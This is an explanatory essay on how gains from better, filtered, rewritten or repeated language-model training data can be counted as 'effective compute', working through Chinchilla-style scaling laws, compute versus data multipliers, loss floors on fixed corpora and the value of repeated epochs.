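# Counting gains from training data in units of compute

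## What effective compute is, and how training data enters it

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence by treating improvements in how developers train models as extra computing power. If a new method matches an older one's performance with a third of the computation, a training run with the new method counts as three times the computation it actually uses. Forecasters like the measure because it puts bigger computers and better methods on one scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. Training computation grew roughly 10,000-fold between them, and four years of better methods added a factor of about 80, so effective compute grew about 800,000-fold.

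"Better methods" includes better training data. A developer who cleans up the text a language model learns from, or finds more of it, usually gets a better model for the same computation. Most accounts of AI progress include this gain in the multiplier, along with the gains from other methods. That is convenient, but text and computation are different resources, and a developer can run out of one while still having plenty of the other.

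### Compute, tokens and loss

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). The model reads its text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it tries to predict the next token. It does this with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For N parameters and D processed tokens, the standard approximation is

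C = 6ND

The 6 in 6ND comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. By this formula, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Google DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula is accurate for ordinary designs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations one by one for six model sizes and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The formula is less accurate for designs in which part of the network skips most tokens, as *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026)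 notes of its own model.

D counts tokens each time the model reads them, so a passage read four times adds four times its length to D and four times as much to C as a single reading would. The number of unique tokens (U) counts the passage only once. An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. A run that reads a trillion different tokens once has the same D as a run that reads 250 billion different tokens four times and, for the same model size, the same C.

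Developers judge the result by its loss on held-out text, which they kept out of training. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Giving 50,000 possible tokens equal probability yields a loss of about 10.8, while Chinchilla-sized models reach about 2.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

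L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Natural text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute or data can bring the loss below E. A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text in a single pass.

The constants in the original paper turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the curve. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and its constants implied that the best use of a compute budget was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which is consistent with Chinchilla's ratio. (The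 data term is still imprecisely estimated, with a standard error of 1,293 on B.) For Chinchilla's own size and token count, the unrounded fit gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.973. The most that a bigger model could remove from this loss is 0.081, and the most that more text could remove is 0.075.

That ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb. Developers now often exceed it by a wide margin on purpose, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. They therefore need more text than the rule suggests, and the amount grows with compute. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Even at a constant 20 to 1, that growth more than doubles the number of training tokens every year.

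The law has two conditions that matter here. First, it describes training on fresh tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling on two other datasets, but they take this to hold only up to one epoch. Second, its constants are specific to one corpus, and the formula has no variable for the quality of the text, only for the amount.

Quality therefore has to be counted elsewhere, usually in D. Effective data is the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same loss as the text actually used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a substitution of this kind to estimate progress. It replaces D with an effective D that grows exponentially with the year of publication, does the same for N, and calculates effective compute from the product of the two. Under this method, a change that makes each token as useful as two doubles effective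 compute, whether or not the model would have benefited from more text.

### A curve that moves left

Most people picture effective compute using a graph of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. An improvement in method shifts the curve to the left, because each level of performance now takes less compute. Anson Ho explains this picture in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI and gives the filtering of training data as one example of an improvement. The size of the shift is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the older method needs to match the newer one at a stated level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute times this multiplier.

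The term "compute multiplier" spread partly through interviews with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which prompted James Betker's blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls the same quantity the compute-equivalent gain and uses it to compare techniques that otherwise have little in common.

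Suppose a lab wants to measure the compute multiplier from a filter that keeps the best tenth of a raw web crawl. It trains one series of models on the raw text and another on the filtered text, always at 20 tokens per parameter, and tests them all on the same benchmark. The raw series reaches a score of 60% with 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The filtered series reaches the same score with 2.9 billion parameters and 58 billion tokens, or 1 × 10^21 FLOP, so the lab reports a 3x compute multiplier.

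The filter cut the compute needed to a third but used almost six times as much raw text. The lab filtered 580 billion raw tokens to get 58 billion, while the unfiltered run needed only 100 billion. One could also compute a data multiplier, which is how many times more unique data the older method needs to reach the same performance. It is 1.7 if one counts tokens after filtering and 0.17 if one counts them before. The extra raw text doesn't matter when the crawl holds many trillions of tokens. But if the crawl held only 300 billion, the filter would leave 30 billion, the model would have to read each token about twice, and the lab could not assume that the 3x gain would hold.

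Researchers at Apple ran a full-scale version of this comparison in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web documents by their similarity to the practice questions of ten standard benchmarks, kept the top 10% of tokens, and trained over 500 models between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. Their selection gave a 4.7x compute gain over unfiltered text. They compared benchmark scores rather than training loss, because easy text gives a low loss whether or not it is useful for training. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited data. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC, one of their two corpora, is 630 billion tokens, whereas production models typically train on 15 trillion or more.

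The 4.7x is an average of gains that varied widely between benchmarks. The same data selection was worth 10.4x on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but 1.8x on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* lists other choices that affect the multiplier, including the level of performance at which to compare methods and the direction of the comparison. The extra compute that old methods need to match new results may differ from the compute that new methods save on old results. These two choices make no difference if the old and new methods' curves of performance against compute are parallel, but otherwise there is no single multiplier to report.

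The curves are not always parallel. The best-measured case concerns model design and comes from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Epoch AI's newsletter describes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design, the LSTM, by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. An improvement like this is a scale-dependent gain, and its multiplier is incomplete without the compute level.

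### Where the data went

Early measurements of this kind could ignore data quality. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. The comparison used the same image collection, ImageNet, throughout, so better images could not account for any of the gain. Data affected the result only through the number of passes over it. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes (epochs), the figure would have been 30 instead of 44.

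Language models have no such fixed corpus. Each generation trains on different text, so a multiplier inferred from released models includes whatever the text contributed. The total is usually called "algorithmic progress", which obscures the contribution of data. Ho now calls that name a bit of a misnomer, since he thinks most of the gain may come from data, and he writes "software progress" instead. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page uses the new term for algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. The broader term describes the total more accurately, but it doesn't specify how much of the gain comes from data.

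### Four ways to change the data

"Better data" covers several operations that change the stock of text in quite different ways. Some of them need computation that the figure for training compute leaves out.

| Change | Unique tokens | Value of a token | Compute of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curation and filtering | Fall, often steeply | Rises, for the tasks the filter favours | Small |
| Repetition | Stay the same | Falls as the passes add up | None outside the training run |
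| Rewriting by a model | Rise, if the originals stay in | May rise or fall | The rewriting model has to run |
| Wholly new text | Rise | Depends on the text | None if people wrote it; generation if a model did |

Curation means choosing, deduplicating, filtering and mixing text that already exists. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used public corpus, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, the public archive of the web. Curation takes little compute compared with training a big model. The complete filtering pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used less than 1% of the compute of the training run that used the filtered data. Pipelines differ in efficiency. *FLUX* (2026) reports 47 processor-hours per terabyte for its own filter and about 300 for two established ones.

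Repeating data increases D without changing the corpus. A repeated token takes exactly as much training compute as a new one, but at some point the model learns less from it.

Rewriting is harder to account for. Of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, 1.9 trillion were produced by a model that rephrased web pages. It rewrote the best pages in five different styles. Each version is new text, so the number of unique tokens goes up, but five paraphrases of a page on photosynthesis don't contain as much information as five different pages on botany. The rewriting also uses compute. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that people who count training compute tend to include only the model that learns from the text and forget the larger model that helped produce it.

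Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, shows how much this can matter. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of BERT's training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. Ho notes that this matters for the definition itself, because distillation shifts the curve left below the teacher's level but doesn't let anyone with the teacher's compute budget surpass the teacher.

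Wholly new text is the simplest case, and the one B/D^β describes. It may come from a fresh crawl, scanned books or people paid to write. A model can also write it without a source document, which also takes compute. Synthetic data includes both this model-written text and text that a model rewrites from existing documents.

### A fixed multiplier?

A gain from data may act as a fixed multiplier on compute, so that a corpus worth 3x at 10^21 FLOP is still worth 3x at 10^25, or its size may depend on how much text and compute the developer has. If the multiplier is fixed, forecasters lose nothing they need by counting data gains as effective compute. If it varies, the same corpus has different multipliers for different developers, and a multiplier measured in a small experiment with plentiful text may be a poor guide to a data-bound run, where more compute on the same corpus barely lowers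 the loss but more fresh text would lower it further.

There is already evidence that the compute multiplier can vary a great deal. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The raw text gave the worst results of the six with little compute, but the best with enough compute and large enough models. As compute increased, every filter's compute multiplier fell past 1 and kept falling. At the lowest loss reached with the raw text, the multiplier was undefined, because no filtered version reached that loss at any amount of compute tested.

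## What the scaling-law algebra implies

Under the Chinchilla law, a gain from data acts exactly as a fixed compute multiplier at every scale if four assumptions hold: every new token is worth the same number of old ones, fresh text never runs out, the developer chooses the best model size for each budget, and the new text doesn't change the law's other constants. When one of these fails, the multiplier usually changes with scale, and sometimes there is no multiplier.

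### When the conversion is exact

Suppose each token of a better corpus is worth q tokens of the old one. A model trained on D of the new tokens then reaches the loss it would have reached on qD old tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

A budget of C FLOP means that ND = C/6. Multiplying both sides by q gives

N · (qD) = qC/6

With the better corpus, the loss depends only on N and qD, whose product is qC/6. A developer with the old corpus and q times the compute faces the same choice, so a developer with either corpus picks the same model size and reaches the same loss. The better corpus therefore has a compute multiplier of q at any C.

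A developer who only wants to match an old result can keep the model the same size and train it on 1/q as many tokens. If q is 2, a model with 2 billion parameters that was trained on 40 billion tokens needs only 20 billion, which halves the compute. A developer who spends the whole budget should build a bigger model. With the exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, when q is 2 the model should be 1.43 times as large and trained on about 70% as many tokens. The data multiplier is also q, so the compute and data measures agree in this case.

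In terms of the formula, the better text has lowered B and changed nothing else. A corpus that lowers B to B′ has q = (B/B′)^(1/β). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) derives the same expression for training recipes whose curves of loss against data share a floor and an exponent. A corpus might also lower A. If that makes each parameter worth p old ones, the same argument gives a multiplier of pq, so any change confined to A and B is a fixed multiplier. (Multiplying gains that researchers measured one at a time is riskier. For a set of changes in model design, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a combined gain of 7.9, where the product of the separate gains was 21.7.)

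The proof doesn't even need the Chinchilla law to be right. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that a simple sum of a model term and a data term predicts loss badly when a model is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum to a power k instead:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Replacing D with qD in this formula gives the same multiplier, q. Any other law in which better text helps only by increasing D also gives q.

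The choice of model size matters more. Many labs keep a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, as in the filtering example, which used 20 tokens per parameter on both corpora. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the refitted law then gives a multiplier of 1.9 for q = 2, which is close to q, but only about 6 for q = 10. The multiplier falls short because the lab uses too much of its compute on tokens and too little on parameters.

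Correcting a bad rule for allocating compute can also make a constant gain from data look scale-dependent. Before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes the Chinchilla law is true and calculates that following the older advice would have taken 3.7 times as much compute as necessary at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, with a larger factor at larger scales. If a developer corrected its allocation and improved its corpus at the same time, the combined gain would grow with compute even if the corpus contributed a constant factor.

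### When the text runs out

Now give the developer a fixed corpus of U tokens and let the model read it once. As the model grows, A/N^α shrinks towards zero, but the data term stays at B/U^β. However large the model, the loss cannot fall below

E + B/U^β

A better corpus of the same size has a lower loss floor, E + B/(qU)^β. For losses between the two floors, the compute multiplier is undefined because no amount of compute can reach them with the old corpus.

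An example shows how the multiplier behaves on the way there. The figures below are calculated from a fitted formula, and nobody has trained these models. The constants are E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, which *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted to models of only 14 million to 600 million parameters. Both corpora hold 10 billion tokens, each run makes at most one pass, and q = 2.

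The data term is 0.741 for the old corpus and 0.548 for the better one, so their loss floors are 2.09 and 1.90. To reach a loss of 2.30 on the old corpus, a developer needs a model term of 2.30 − 1.35 − 0.741 = 0.209, which takes 37 billion parameters. On the better corpus, the model term can be 0.402, which takes 3.7 billion. Both models train on 10 billion tokens, so compute is proportional to model size, and the old corpus requires about 10 times as much.

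| Loss | Old corpus | Better corpus | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.30 | 82 million parameters, 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP | 82 million parameters, 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP | 2 |
| 2.55 | 2.3 billion parameters, 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.67 billion parameters, 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 3.5 |
| 2.30 | 37 billion parameters, 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.7 billion parameters, 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 10 |
| 2.15 | 3.3 trillion parameters, 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 19 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 170 |
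| 2.05 | Unreachable | 116 billion parameters, 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP | Undefined |

At losses above 3.23, neither developer needs its whole corpus, and the multiplier is exactly 2, as in the proof. Below 3.23, the developer with the old corpus has less text than it would like and has to compensate with a bigger model. Below 2.74, the same is true of the developer with the better corpus, and the multiplier then grows without limit as the loss approaches 2.09.

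The data multiplier is 2 in every row. A developer with 20 billion old tokens instead of 10 billion could match each result on the better corpus, including the result at 2.05, with a model of the same size. The figure of 170 mostly measures how poorly adding parameters substitutes for adding text. A forecaster who read it as a 170-fold gain in effective compute would badly overestimate the corpus's value to a developer with text to spare, for whom it is worth a factor of 2.

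The exact numbers are unreliable. Qin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 7,677 to 34,475 for B, and their estimate of β ranges from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on how many outliers, from zero to thirty, they drop from 356 runs. The gap between the two floors is 0.19 with their constants but 0.10 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. The lower rows also describe huge models trained on very little text, and Videau and colleagues found errors of several percent in the Chinchilla law for the most unbalanced runs. A 3% error at a loss of 2.15 is 0.065, which is more than the distance to the old floor. The figure of 170 could as easily be about 12, or undefined.

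The existence of a floor is better supported. Under the Videau formula, an infinitely large model trained on a fixed corpus still has a loss of E + (B/U^β)^k. Repeating the text lowers this floor, but if repeated tokens lose value fast enough, the floor remains. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an earlier formula in which effective data approaches a ceiling as the developer adds epochs.

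Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, think the data term reflects the number of optimisation steps. In their view, loss appears to fall with data only because most large runs use new tokens at every step. If they are right, a developer with a large and varied corpus could keep lowering the loss by reusing it. Single-pass runs cannot separate the effect of steps from that of unique tokens, because the two increase together.

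Filtering changes both U and q. Suppose a filter keeps a fraction f of a raw crawl, and each token it keeps is worth q average raw tokens. With plentiful text, the compute multiplier is q. With a fixed crawl of R tokens, the filtered corpus is worth fqR raw tokens, so it has a lower floor than the raw crawl only if fq is greater than 1. But fq can't exceed 1 if token values add up and the discarded text had any value. A filter that keeps a tenth of the crawl, with each kept token worth four raw ones, would have a multiplier of 4 at first but leave only 40% of the crawl's effective data. With enough compute, the raw text would give a lower loss, as it did for Mohri and colleagues.

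### A change in the exponent

Text could also change how fast the loss falls with more data, which means changing β. With plentiful text and the best model size for each budget, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−s), where

s = αβ/(α + β)

If better text increases β, it also increases s to a new value, s′. The multiplier then grows as C^(s′/s − 1), where C is the compute of the newer run.

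The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM follows this pattern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fits s = 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The ratio is 1.39, so the multiplier grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

A change in β has a weaker effect, because the model term keeps falling at its old rate. Raising β from 0.435 to 0.50 in the fit above raises s only from 0.171 to 0.181. The compute multiplier therefore grows by about 13% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the data multiplier grows by 41% for each tenfold increase in data. A study that compared only compute-optimal runs could easily miss such a change.

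Theorists disagree about whether different text gives different exponents. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two statistics of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and the other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. The formula has no free parameters and closely matches measured scaling on the TinyStories and WikiText corpora. If the formula is right, a corpus with different statistics can have a different exponent.

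Liu and Gore, by contrast, derive an exponent of 1/3 for data from the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and they expect the details of the text to affect mainly the coefficients. If so, every data gain would be a fixed compute multiplier as long as text was plentiful, and often a large one. Halving the data coefficient, for example, would make each new token worth 2^3 = 8 old ones, for a multiplier of 8. Their formula fits published losses from three families of models, but they present the claim as a hypothesis that needs more verification. Controlled training runs are needed to determine whether real filters change exponents.

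Most estimates of progress assume a fixed multiplier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a model's capability as a linear function of the logarithm of its training compute, and assumes that better methods shift the line without changing its slope. According to its appendix, a change of slope would make the gain depend on scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives some support to the assumption of a fixed slope, since it considers improvements in constants more common than improvements in exponents.

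Efficiency gains extrapolated from a measured difference in exponents are sensitive to errors in that difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels, mostly by extending the Transformer and LSTM curves far beyond the measured runs. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way and held the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

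### A change in the floor

E is the last constant that text could change. It depends partly on how predictable the test text is, so it varies between corpora. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* collects estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for several web corpora. If a developer tests each model on text from its own training corpus, two runs can differ in E because the models are predicting different text. A corpus of boilerplate, for example, would have a very low E. A compute multiplier calculated from losses on different test texts would be meaningless.

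Using the same test text for every run solves this problem but doesn't guarantee the same E. A model trained only on recipes would remain poor at predicting case law however many recipes it was trained on. If a better corpus covers something the old one lacks, the old corpus has a higher E on the shared test text, and the multiplier is undefined for any loss below that value, even with unlimited text.

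A small drop in E can produce a large compute multiplier when the target loss is close to E. If new text lowers E by 0.02 and changes nothing else, with α and β as in the worked example, the multiplier is 1.26 when the target loss is 0.5 above the old E, 2.9 when it is 0.1 above, and 57 when it is 0.02 above.

An error of 0.02 in estimating E would have the same effect, and researchers don't know E nearly that well. Qin and colleagues' 95% interval for E runs from 1.0 to 1.6. On one set of 302 runs, Videau and colleagues estimated E at 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 with their own. None of those runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish a constant floor from a term that is still slowly falling, and Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the loss can fall almost to zero.

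### A law with quality in it

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a variable for quality to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Q lies between 0 and 1, and Q = 1 means clean, representative text. The paper gives two ways to calculate it. One is to subtract the share of corrupted data from 1, so a corpus with 10% corruption has Q = 0.9. The other is to add up a corpus's faults, such as noise, repetition or poor coverage, into a deficiency score Δ and set Q = e^(−Δ). The constant γ measures how strongly the loss responds to Q.

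The data term equals B/(D · Q^(γ/β))^β, so the effective data is D · Q^(γ/β). Raising quality from Q₁ to Q₂ makes each token worth q = (Q₂/Q₁)^(γ/β) tokens of quality Q₁. Under this law, every quality gain is therefore equivalent to a fixed compute multiplier when text is plentiful. This result assumes that Q appears only in the data term, which needs to be tested by experiment.

The researchers tested the formula by deliberately damaging good text. For next-word prediction, they took samples of 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens from C4, a filtered web corpus. They damaged between 0% and 50% of the documents in each sample by replacing half of each document's tokens with random ones. Q was the share of documents they left alone. They repeated each combination of seven noise levels and three sample sizes three times, for 63 runs. Another 63 runs used English–German translation pairs, with blank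 tokens instead of random ones.

The fit gives β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401 for next-word prediction, and β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173 for translation. Simple theories of noisy data give exponents of 1 or 2, and γ is well below 1 in both cases, so Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models withstand noise better than theory predicts. But the theoretical exponents describe how effective data falls with quality, so they should be compared with γ/β, as a derivation in the paper's appendix implies. For next-word prediction γ/β is 1.01, so damaging half the documents halves the effective data. The damaged documents contribute almost nothing, although half of their tokens are intact. Translation does show some robustness, since its ratio is 0.69 and damaging half the documents leaves 62% of the effective data.

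The formula fits less well at the largest data size. Damaging half the documents raised the next-word loss by 0.30 at 0.1 billion tokens, 0.13 at 1 billion and 0.09 at 10 billion, while the fitted law predicts 0.31, 0.12 and 0.05. On the fitted curve for clean text, the damaged corpus is equivalent to a clean one about half its size at the two smaller data sizes, but only about 30% of its size at the largest. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one data size and on the fitted floor, but it suggests that noise may also raise E or change β. In that case, the gain from cleaning the text would depend on scale.

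The experiments don't directly measure the effect of model size, because each task used a single model. The fitted "E" of 3.44 for next-word prediction therefore includes the A/N^α term. It also depends on the test, rising to about 4.5 when the researchers scored the same models on unfamiliar text, while β barely changed.

A bigger limitation is that random tokens are a poor stand-in for bad web text. To check that more noise destroys more meaning, Subramanyam and colleagues compared damaged documents with the originals using another model's numerical summaries of their meaning, and found that the similarity fell steadily as the noise increased. But a spam page or a product listing is usually grammatical and easy to predict, and a model learns little from it that is useful for other text. A hundred near-copies of a good article are repetitive but contain no noise. The deficiency score could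 in principle cover such faults, but someone has to choose a weight for each, and the noise tests don't help with that choice. The tests also assign Q = 1 to C4 as it stands, so they provide no estimate of what a better corpus would be worth.

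## Training runs that repeat the same text

Repetition is the easiest data change to study by experiment because the text itself stays the same. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same number of tokens, one with fresh text and the other with repeated text. The gap in loss measures how much less the repeated tokens helped.

### A discount on repeated tokens

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison at three compute budgets, as part of a study of more than 400 models. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and the longest runs processed 900 billion tokens or made 1,500 passes over a small corpus. In the largest comparison, two runs each trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens. The first made a single pass over its data, and the second made four passes over 44 billion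 tokens. The second run's loss was only 0.5% higher.

Benchmark scores also changed little up to about four epochs. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 44.5 after one epoch, 44.3 after four, 41.4 after 14 and 28.9 after 44, with the same total number of training tokens each time. On this scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect result is 100.

To turn such results into effective data, Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each pass over the corpus is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. If the first pass is worth U fresh tokens, the second is worth (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. With R* = (1 − δ)/δ, the sum is close to

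effective data = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where R is the number of extra epochs after the first. They fitted R* = 15.4 to 182 of their runs, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. As R grows, the exponential term vanishes and effective data approaches U(1 + R*), or 16.4U. Under this formula, a developer can never get more out of a corpus by repeating it than a single pass over 16.4 times as much fresh text would give.

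Suppose a developer has 10 billion unique tokens and a model of fixed size. Four epochs process 40 billion tokens, which under the formula are equivalent to 37.3 billion fresh tokens, so 93% of the compute counts. Forty epochs process 400 billion tokens, equivalent to 152 billion fresh tokens, so 38% of the compute counts. The fortieth pass uses as much compute as the first but adds about 8% as much effective data.

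Both percentages are probably too high. Loss changes slowly with data, so a small gap in loss can correspond to a larger gap in effective data. Under the single-epoch law that Muennighoff and colleagues used, a 0.5% higher loss for their 8.7-billion-parameter model corresponds to about 17% fewer fresh tokens, whereas the formula implies 7% fewer. The figure for forty epochs has a more serious problem, because the formula assumes that extra epochs can stop helping but can't do harm. In some of the runs, including those with 44 epochs, loss started to rise partway through training, and the models ended up much worse than the formula predicted.

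Muennighoff and colleagues removed most such runs before fitting, reasoning that a developer could stop training early or use a smaller model. This is reasonable for planning a run, but it leaves out the cases where converting a finished run into effective compute is least accurate.

The value of R* also depends on the rest of the formula. Muennighoff and colleagues apply a second discount to parameters in excess of about one per 20 unique tokens, on the theory that a very large model has little left to learn from a small corpus. When they dropped that discount and refitted the formula, R* fell from 15.4 to 2.9. The ceiling would then be 3.9U, and only 10% of the compute in the forty-epoch example would count. The version with both discounts explains 78% of the variation in loss instead of 74%, but this small improvement is weak evidence for a ceiling four times as high.

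### When more training raises the loss

Justin Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell University, in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replace the discount with a penalty. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

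L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

The data term counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh. The last term adds a penalty for overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training text that make the model worse at predicting other text. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token, since a big model can memorise a small corpus more easily. Once another epoch adds more to the penalty than it takes off the data term, further training raises the loss.

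On the runs with more than one epoch, this version explains 95% of the variation in loss, while a refitted version of the 2023 discount explains 58%. A version with four fitted constants instead of one explains 99%, and its penalty grows faster than linearly with both the number of extra epochs (R^1.68) and the model size (N^1.35).

The table below shows the share of processed tokens that counts as fresh, calculated with the four-constant version. All combinations lie within the range of model sizes, corpora and epochs that the researchers used in training. The last column gives the 2023 formula's values, which are the same for every model and corpus.

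| Epochs | 50M parameters, 200M unique tokens | 250M parameters, 800M unique tokens | 250M parameters, 200M unique tokens | 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 91% | 93% |
| 8 | 94% | 75% | 61% | 83% |
| 16 | 75% | 32% | 17% | 66% |

At four epochs, the choice of model or formula hardly matters. At 16 epochs, the small model still gets three quarters of the value of fresh text, while the larger model on the same corpus gets about a sixth. For the larger model, the last eight passes reduce the value of the data: its 200 million unique tokens are worth 980 million fresh ones after eight epochs but only 550 million after 16.

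Lovelace and colleagues also tested their law by using it to choose the size of new models. For 500 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as fresh, gave 390 million parameters and 8 epochs. The resulting model had a perplexity of 18.95. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) For twice the compute, the Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the resulting model was worse, with a perplexity of 20.44.

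Under the new law, the best choice for the larger budget was 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 17.73, down from 18.48 for its choice at the smaller budget. But the average loss on the answers to 19 benchmarks rose from 1.30 to 1.34 bits per byte. These are single runs at tiny budgets, but they show performance falling as physical compute increased on a fixed corpus.

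### Refitting the 2023 runs

The two studies disagree about how to use extra compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues found that parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, so they advised training smaller models for more epochs. They thought Galactica, which has 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 epochs, should have had about 40 billion parameters and been trained for almost 13 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues advised training larger models for fewer epochs.

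The disagreement comes mostly from the single-epoch law underneath the discounts. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted this law to data points from Hoffmann and colleagues rather than to their own runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had also trained on the web corpus C4, but with different preprocessing and software. Lovelace and colleagues checked the law against the 29 single-epoch runs from the 2023 study, which repeat no text, and found an R² (the share of variation explained) of only 0.711. Refitting the constants to those 29 runs raised it to 0.989.

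The correction removed the case for small models. For a corpus of 25 billion unique tokens, the original fit of the 2023 formula gave smaller optimal models than the Chinchilla law does, while the refit gives larger ones. The constant that controls how fast excess parameters lose value rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which effectively eliminated the discount on those parameters. That discount had mainly been compensating for errors in the single-epoch law.

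Muennighoff and colleagues supported their advice with an experiment. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model 27% smaller than the size given by the Chinchilla law reached a lower loss. But that size came from the same ill-fitting constants, which give 8.9 billion parameters as the best size for a single pass over fresh text. Constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the 2023 runs give about 5.5 billion. The smaller model may have reached a lower loss simply because the original size was too big, even for fresh text.

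The finding about four epochs still holds because it comes from comparing runs directly, although with the newer constants the 0.5% gap in loss corresponds to 12% fewer fresh tokens instead of 17%. R* is less stable. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the discount on tokens alone, R* came out at 23.8 for the 2023 runs and 7.8 for their own. The same formula therefore limits what a developer can gain by repeating a corpus to about 25U in one case and 9U in the other.

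### A method with two multipliers

Part of the variation in R* comes from how developers train their models. Weight decay is a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Lovelace and colleagues compared a standard setting of 0.1 with a strong setting of 1.0 and changed nothing else about the training method. The strong setting cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%.

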